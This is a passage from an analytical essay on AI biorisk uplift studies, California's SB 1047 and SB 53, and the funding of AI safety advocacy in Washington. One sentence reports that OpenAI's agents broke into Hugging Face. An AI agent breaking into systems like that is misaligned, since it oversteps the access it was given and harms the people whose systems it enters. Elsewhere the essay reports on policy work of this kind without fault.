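One of Gopal's co-authors replied to 1a3orn in the comments on the essay. The co-author agreed that a group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it "for various reasons". The co-author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the forecast. A model that can explain experimental design to a cancer researcher can probably also explain it to someone who wants to cause harm.

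Other readers thought that 1a3orn had been unfair to GovAI, which had said in a footnote to its paper that it did not claim existing models were too risky. The two sides were partly talking about different models, since the critics wanted evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and GovAI was worried about their successors. But a policy paper that cites experiments on current models to support a forecast makes this confusion likely, and most legislators will not read the footnote that clears it up.

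The suspicion that the foundation ordered the conclusions has less support. A commenter who had worked for another of its grantees could recall only one project there that the foundation had requested, a set of case studies on standards. The commenter also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where the researcher worked whom 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Still, a funder can bias a field without ordering conclusions if it mostly supports people who already think the risk is large.

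Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended its interest in the subject to Politico. He said that data about catastrophes is always limited because they haven't happened yet, and that critics had called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative before COVID-19. This is a good reason to study an unlikely danger, but it does not explain the missing comparison group, which required only some more volunteers.

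Secrecy makes this research harder to check. Gopal and colleagues sensibly withheld the detailed chat logs and the routes to the virus, because publishing them might help an attacker, but most readers then had to trust the researchers' scoring. A comparison group would have helped here too, since a team can publish two groups' scores without revealing what either group found. The researchers had also trained the unguarded model on virology articles, and critics said the articles might be the source of the dangerous information. The researchers later revised the paper to say that this training had made no appreciable difference, but 1a3orn objected that the revised version contained no experiment to support this.

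### RAND and OpenAI add comparison groups

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a better-designed study in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of experts play attackers and plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). The study found that the models available at the time "did not measurably change the risk", according to RAND's summary.

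Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks in April 2023 and $10 million for research on biosecurity in May, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). RAND's chief executive could spend both grants as he chose, so they do not prove that the foundation paid for this study. RAND denied that any funder could influence its findings. The published result supports that denial, because RAND reported no measurable effect even though it had just received these grants from a foundation worried about AI and biology.

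RAND's message to politicians had been more alarming. Jeff Alstott, one of its scientists, testified to a Senate panel in September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott could have feared future models without contradicting his colleagues' finding that current ones had no effect, but the senators heard his testimony four months before RAND published the study's final results.

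OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) in the same month, reporting a study it had run on its own model, GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could have been due to chance.

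Walsh (2024) warned against treating the two studies as conclusive because both experiments were limited. RAND's had only 15 groups of three people, enough to detect a very large effect but not a modest one. Both studies also examined written answers, and a person with an excellent plan may still fail in the laboratory. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, told VentureBeat that AI models could plausibly matter for national security within two years, for example by helping someone develop biological weapons.

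News readers would have got a very different impression. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) thought that headlines such as Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy" suggested AI was putting sophisticated weapons within the reach of any malicious person.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work of biology. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the participants used. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the trial's design.

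To guard against bias, the researchers registered their main hypothesis in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups at random, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Some of the people involved had also worked on the earlier research. Anjali Gopal, by then at Anthropic, helped design and run the trial, and her former co-author Lennart Justen sat on its adjudication committee.

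The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks separate and used non-pathogenic materials. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the three companies' leading models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Neither group received technical instruction.

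Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference means very little. The low success rates in both groups were a bigger problem. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

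Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 14 would complete it with AI, but the number could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 26.

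Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without AI, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

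The trial gives little support to the early claims but doesn't refute them. The models of mid-2025 clearly did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. However, the forecasters had expected AI to make success on the core sequence 2.25 times as likely (27% against 12%), and the researchers' estimated range, 0.69 to 2.35, includes that figure. Gopal and colleagues had also been writing about future models, and newer models have since replaced those in the trial.

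The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attack, in ways that could make the danger look larger or smaller. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps someone set one up or obtain materials. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and more practised users might have got more help from it. Future users may also have better tools. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expected AI agents to start running specialised biological software for their users and explaining the results in plain language.

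Risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people would try to make a weapon and what else would stop them, so even a precise figure for uplift would not be an estimate of risk. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote a separate report on how to estimate risk from uplift, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

### How the developers rate their own models

The companies had already classified some of the models in the trial as possibly dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "high" capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The AI group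 could use Opus 4 from the first day of the trial and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks.

These ratings are consistent with the trial. The companies said they could not exclude a dangerous level of help, and the trial's interval, which reaches 2.62, does not exclude it either. The companies were deciding how cautious to be before anyone had good evidence. A developer that waits for a laboratory trial to make that decision will get the results long after it has released the model.

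In June 2026, Anthropic made the more worrying judgement that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A trial with inexperienced students can't test that judgement, because well-resourced attackers could hire trained scientists. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company's judgement, as they did in 2023, when 1a3orn complained about its unpublished data.

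Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the models released in 2026. A conclusive one would be expensive. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Those groups would be more than four times as large as the ones in Hong and colleagues' trial, which involved almost 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory sessions. Their trial ended in August 2025, and by the time they published the results in February 2026, the companies had released newer models.

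## California's bill SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. California's legislature passed the bill, SB 1047, in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three sponsors. The Center had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

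In 2016 Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk would lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers hostile. The fight over SB 1047 is the closest thing to a test of that fear. People who had publicised the risk did produce a bill, but it did not become law. AI researchers split over the bill rather than turning against safety as a group, and some of the most eminent campaigned for it.

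### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 calculations. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 calculations before the bill covered the model. From 2027 a state agency could change the calculation threshold, but it could not lower the cost threshold. A company that adapted someone else's covered model became a "developer" only if it spent more than $10 million on the computing.

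Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a protocol for testing it and managing its risks. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or similar weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included equally severe harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

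From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer every year, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

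The bill also did not count harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably have found without the model. The Llama 2 hackathon had lacked this comparison.

The final text's definition of "derivatives" is puzzling. Developers were responsible for derivatives of their models, but a fine-tuned copy counted as one only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that someone has retrained for $200 to remove its safeguards, and such copies were the main worry about published weights. A court might still have found that the original model had "materially enabled" a harm, so it is unclear how much the wording protected companies that publish weights.

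### How the bill changed

The law firm Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill. Developers would have had to consider whether they could make a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. The earlier version also covered more models. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it used the same 10^26 threshold but set no minimum cost, and it included models that could be expected to perform about as well as those above the threshold. The later $100 million minimum protected small companies, but it also exempted any dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

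Wiener made his largest concessions in mid-August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that some of the changes came from Anthropic. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that he also gave up a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the release ban to cover models that "will" cause a critical harm rather than those that "can". He made one requirement tougher by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

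The concessions won over few declared opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked California's legislators for the added flexibility and clarity, but told them that the bill still had "substantial problems". Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed the stricter version in May by 32 votes to 1. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Senate's August vote on the milder version as 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate therefore grew as the bill got weaker, probably because lobbying had increased.

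### The sponsors and their donors

In California, the "sponsors" of a bill are the outside groups that propose or champion it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Economic Security's statement on the veto was about the power and profits of technology companies, whereas the Action Fund's was about catastrophic threats that might appear quickly. The coalition therefore included more than just people worried about extinction.

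The Action Fund's best-documented donor is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped to pay for the Puerto Rico conference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organises much of his giving, lists $600,000 for the Action Fund in 2023. It also lists $1 million in 2024. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a further $1,621,000 that advisers recommended for the Action Fund later that year, along with $50,000 for Encode Justice. The three sums for the Action Fund total about $3.2 million over two years. All the 2024 money was for general support, and some of it may have arrived after the veto, so it is unclear how much of it paid for work on the bill.

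Open Philanthropy gave its grants to the Center for AI Safety, not to the Action Fund. Its last grant came before Wiener introduced the bill but was meant to last about a year, so it probably supported the parent organisation during much of the campaign.

Tallinn also gave $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the Montreal institute where Yoshua Bengio works, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Bengio and the sponsor therefore had a donor in common, which a legislator who treated their support as wholly independent would have missed. The grant isn't evidence that Bengio's support was bought, since he had already signed both of the public warnings of 2023.

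### The researchers who disagreed

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They were deeply concerned about the next generation of AI, and pointed out that the bill would not require companies to get a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there.

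Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern boom in image recognition, opposed the bill. In a commentary for *Fortune*, Li (2024) argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She wrote that no developer could predict every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs". She also objected to the shutdown requirement, according to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, and thought the bill did not address the problems AI was actually causing.

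Li's argument is weak if she meant that start-ups would have to comply, because hardly any could spend $100 million on training one model. The final text also limited the shutdown duty to training and to models that the developer controlled, so no company would have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. But small companies often build on models that larger ones publish. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models for fear of a lawsuit, start-ups would have suffered even though the bill did not cover them. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open development, warned that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models. Whether it was right depends on how Meta would have responded, which is unknown because the governor vetoed the bill.

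Bengio (2024) replied to Li that the bill was a "measured first step" with light requirements. Marcus, a cognitive scientist best known for doubting that language models are as clever as they seem, also wrote to her, arguing that she had misread the bill and offered too little as an alternative. His support for SB 1047 shows that people could favour it without expecting superintelligence soon.

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed the bill, as they had opposed the pause. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and saw no sense in holding the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. Supporters could answer that a motor does not give its buyer instructions for building the bomb. LeCun went further and dismissed existential risk as an illusion spread by a few think tanks.

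Li and Ng could in principle have accepted a different law against catastrophic harm, but no amendment could have satisfied LeCun, because he rejected the reason for having any such law.

### Objections to the text and to its backers

Most organised opponents objected to the text of the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Google, Meta and OpenAI made much the same argument, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), and OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported.

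Other critics distrusted the people behind the bill. Many claimed that large AI companies were using it to shut out smaller competitors. Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic did so after the amendments. Alexander was an interested party, as one of the six people in the group that recommended most of the Action Fund's later money from Tallinn. The companies' opposition is still good evidence against a joint plot by the industry. Anthropic might have gained from rules it could already meet, but its support was oddly hesitant for a company trying to shut out competitors. It told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain.

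Distrust of the bill's backers is the reputational harm that most concerns a donor, because it can carry over to the next bill. It is also hard to measure, since a company that dislikes a law has every reason to attack its supporters' motives and would do so no matter who had paid them.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. He thought that a law for only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

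Newsom took the danger seriously. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said the state might have to act without Congress. He had also signed more than a dozen bills about specific AI risks in the 30 days before his veto.

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points in time to make changes. His complaint has some merit, since covering smaller models would have met Newsom's first objection but strengthened Li's. But Newsom was right about the gap. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful reasoning model, and put the computing cost of the main training run behind it at under $6 million. Even if the true cost was ten times as high, the bill would have exempted the model.

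Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence. His office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey is evidence that researchers are concerned, but it doesn't show that audits or shutdown plans would reduce the risk.

### Was the bill premature?

Evidence about the risk was thin in 2024. The RAND and OpenAI studies had found no statistically significant benefit from language models to people planning biological attacks. A supporter could reply that thin evidence was a reason to base the law on tests, since a developer whose model turned out to be harmless could release it after doing the paperwork. The paperwork would still have cost money, but little compared with a $100 million training run.

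The remedy had bigger problems. Developers had to judge whether a risk was "unreasonable" when there was no agreed way to measure it. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was worse than those of comparable companies, but the comparison would be little help if all the protocols were poor. The audits were the most obviously premature part, because auditors were supposed to follow regulations from a state agency that had until January 2027 to issue its first ones, a year after the audits were due to begin.

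The duty to report incidents looks much better in hindsight. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Less than two years after the veto, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in raised the risk enough to count, but the drafters had anticipated this kind of event. SB 1047 was a useful first attempt with some premature rules, and later legislators mostly kept the parts that needed the least new science.

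### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a group on how California should regulate advanced AI. Their June 2025 report favoured openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Li had opposed SB 1047 but was willing to work on AI safety rules.

Wiener used the report in writing a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security also sponsored SB 53, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not.

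SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations and applied its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. So Newsom signed a law that left out small, cheap models, which he had criticised SB 1047 for doing. Either he had cared less about that gap than about the burden on companies, or he was willing to accept it in a law that required so little of them.

The companies were friendlier to SB 53 than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked California to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's. Meta called the finished law a positive step.

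New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act while asking for a national law. But a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill. Illinois's SB 315 came in July 2026, and California adopted further AI laws that September.

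Some of SB 1047's supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, also backed SB 813, a California bill that relied on independent expert bodies to certify developers. They called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". This is much stronger praise than "bare minimum", and suggests that they hadn't thought SB 1047 was the best possible law either.

### Hardened opposition or groundwork?

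The fight over SB 1047 may have taught AI companies and investors to treat safety advocates as political enemies. The growing vote against the bill in the Senate supports this reading, as does later political spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes rival political groups, including Build American AI, which promotes the industry-friendly federal rules that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer. Another possible explanation is that these companies had far more to lose by then and might have organised against any state law.

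On the second interpretation, SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass. It made companies say in detail which rules they could accept, and Newsom's veto led to the report behind SB 53. Senator Wiener then passed SB 53 with several of the same provisions as SB 1047. But a mild transparency law might have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with one, in which case the fight over SB 1047 delayed such a law by a year. Alternatively, legislators may have found SB 53 mild only because they remembered SB 1047.

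Both readings could be true, since one is mainly about companies and the other about legislators. Voting records would help distinguish them. If many legislators who opposed SB 1047 voted for SB 53, then SB 1047 did not harden them, although they may have voted for SB 53 only because it was weaker. Comparing states would be more informative. If the fight hardened the industry, companies should have resisted similar bills more fiercely in California than in states that had no such fight. Internal documents from the new political funds could show whether their donors were reacting to SB 1047, to later bills or to the prospect of a federal law.

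None of that would measure the damage to researchers' goodwill, which worried Karnofsky most. Measuring it would require asking the same scientists before and after such a fight whether they would advise a safety group, take its money or let a student work on its problems. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024, three months after the veto, found more concern about extinction than the year before, but a researcher who fears extinction may still refuse to work with people who tried to regulate their laboratory.

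## Policy work in Washington: what donors funded and what they declined

A policy group that takes a donor's money may also take on the donor's enemies and scandals. But a donor who declines to fund policy work for this reason can also do harm, because a useful proposal may then have nobody promoting it in Congress. Funders of AI safety ran into both problems in Washington from 2022 on.

### The money from FTX

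In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a charitable fund, the Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then effective altruism's most famous donor.

Only part of this money was for AI safety. Future Fund (2022) described its purpose as improving "humanity's long-term prospects", and one of its larger grants was $10 million to a start-up working on a COVID vaccine. To test new ways of giving money away quickly, the fund held an open call for applications and ran a "regranting" programme, in which outsiders chose some of the grants. As a result, many small groups and individuals came to depend on a donor they knew little about.

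FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Grantees lost the payments they were still expecting. They also risked having to return money they had already received, because the people managing a bankrupt company can try to recover its past gifts for its creditors. A group that had received $1 million and spent $600,000 of it would have to raise $600,000 elsewhere to meet a demand for the full amount.

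The Center for AI Safety was one of the groups that FTX's new managers pursued. In October 2023 they told a court that they wanted information about $6.5 million given to the center, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The payments were made from May to September 2022 and together exceeded Open Philanthropy's grant to the center that November. The managers asked for permission to issue subpoenas, saying the center had not answered requests to provide the information voluntarily. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* also mentions a phone call in August and emails in early October, so the two sides had at least been in contact.

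Other grantees settled. BERI, a non-profit that supports university research on existential risks, returned all its FTX money. The American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, also settled. In a forum discussion started by the user habryka, a representative of Effective Ventures wrote that it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute more. The deadline for new claims apparently passed in November 2024, which protected most grantees whom the managers had not yet sued.

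Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, and supported some of the affected organisations separately. This reduced the damage but left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### Did the scandal spread to AI safety?

Nobody measured how FTX's collapse affected the reputation of AI safety. The surveys were about effective altruism, and they found much more damage inside the movement than outside it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* summarizes them most fully. In December 2022, members of the movement rated their satisfaction with it at about 7.5 out of 10, down between half a point and one point. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied. Over 30% of members had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

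Most outsiders had not noticed effective altruism's connection to FTX. Among 233 university students who had heard of effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what it meant or where they had come across it. This is a weak test of opinion, since a student may think less of the movement because of the scandal without mentioning it. Americans who had heard of both effective altruism and FTX had a much lower opinion of the movement than those who had heard only of effective altruism, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

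New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away part of their income, also fell in 2023, to about 70% below the previous year's rate. The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month and began to lose about 150 a month. Disillusionment may explain some of this, but FTX had also been paying for outreach, so its collapse could have slowed recruitment even if nobody's opinion had changed.

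The opinions that matter to a funder of AI policy are those of officials and AI researchers, but none of the surveys covered them. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports claims that people who worked in policy were "unusually spooked", and calls them plausible. One of its authors suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much other people cared. A person familiar with effective altruism's own research later reported that friendly organisations had explicitly refused to associate with the movement in public. This is the most direct evidence that the stigma spread, but it is one person's account and does not name the organisations.

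### The Horizon fellows

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described effective altruism as "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". The article was about a different donor, Open Philanthropy, which in 2022 had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. A 1970 law allows non-profits to do this.

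More than a dozen fellows were at work by then. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI while Blumenthal was proposing to require licences for AI companies. Current and former fellows also worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded directly. Open Philanthropy had given one of these think tanks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

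Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He wanted full disclosure.

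The foundation did have ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in the company and promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the foundation's case studies on cryonics and nanotechnology, sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation said that he had no financial interest in the company.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. He said Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to the foundation, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". Both men pointed out that other organisations,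 including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also paid for congressional fellows.

In an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Both statements could be sincere and the fellows could still lean one way, because a foundation does not have to give fellows instructions if most applicants already agree with it.

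There is little evidence that this changed any law. An Open Philanthropy web page said that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", and two of them attended a closed Senate meeting on AI. But the article did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to suit a donor. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips and science.

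The programme was not very secret either. Horizon's website listed where fellows worked, and reporters could look up many of Open Philanthropy's grants. There is better evidence of hidden influence in the case of Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who later testified to the Senate about biological risks. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties, and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final, which is a normal reason to keep a draft private, but the staff members had already received it and the public had no chance to object.

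Critics and supporters agreed that donors had this opening because Congress employed so few people who understood technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary, and that offices needed their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Applying Stretton's rule in 2023 would have reduced one kind of outside influence on Congress but probably increased its dependence on the companies. The disclosure Skaggs demanded would have had much smaller drawbacks.

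### From a news report to a political weapon

Other outlets soon made the story more sinister. Four days after Politico's article, Fortune (2023) said the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Daily Caller News Foundation called it "left-wing billionaire-backed". Several critics in Politico's article had instead complained that the network was too close to big companies and took too little interest in bias and privacy, so the same grants could alarm readers on both the left and the right.

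*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published a week after the first report, described several new, well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted to limit the development of advanced models. The donors' influence was easier to see here because the groups argued openly for policies.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's criticism of Horizon. It added that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board and had told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action". This is good evidence that RAND had influence, but it does not show that a donor bought it, since governments are supposed to use think tanks' research.

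Horizon's supporters see its record differently. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. A donor would see this as evidence that the training had a lasting effect, though Stretton would presumably see it as evidence of lasting influence.

By 2025 people in the AI industry were also spending openly on politics. The backers of the campaign against Alex Bores in New York, for example, had a much more direct financial interest in its outcome than Moskovitz had in Horizon's work. This spending weakens the suggestion that only one side was influenced by rich donors, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure. Supporters of AI safety also had political committees, which Transformer urged to be more open about their donors. Opponents can fairly accuse a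 safety group of secrecy if it hides its funders.

It is unclear how much attacks on donors achieve. Opponents of SB 1047 attacked its backers' motives, but the governor's veto message was about the bill's text. Such attacks may matter more before a bill exists, when legislators are deciding whose calls to return.

### A group that lost its funding

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 it could no longer pay any of its staff and shut down. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, then blamed how AI safety funders chose grants.

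He estimated that American AI policy had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that researchers had already produced about a dozen good proposals, but that these were "orphaned" because nobody was turning them into bills or persuading legislators to vote on them. More research, he thought, could make advocates more effective but could not replace them, because politicians hear competing demands all day and an idea needs many people to repeat it.

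Green-Lowe traced the imbalance to the funders' staff. By his count, their grantmaking teams had four people with a research background for every one with experience in political advocacy. Researchers find research proposals easier to judge, and may know and like the applicants. He also reviewed the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism.

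All five funders had turned the center down. Open Philanthropy wrote that it held the center's policy ideas "in high regard" and that the center's lobbying record was better than the foundation had first thought. But it doubted the center's "political aptitudes" and set an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups of this legal type, partly because donations to them are taxed less favourably. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, thought the center was doing good work but had found more promising uses for its donors' money. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection.

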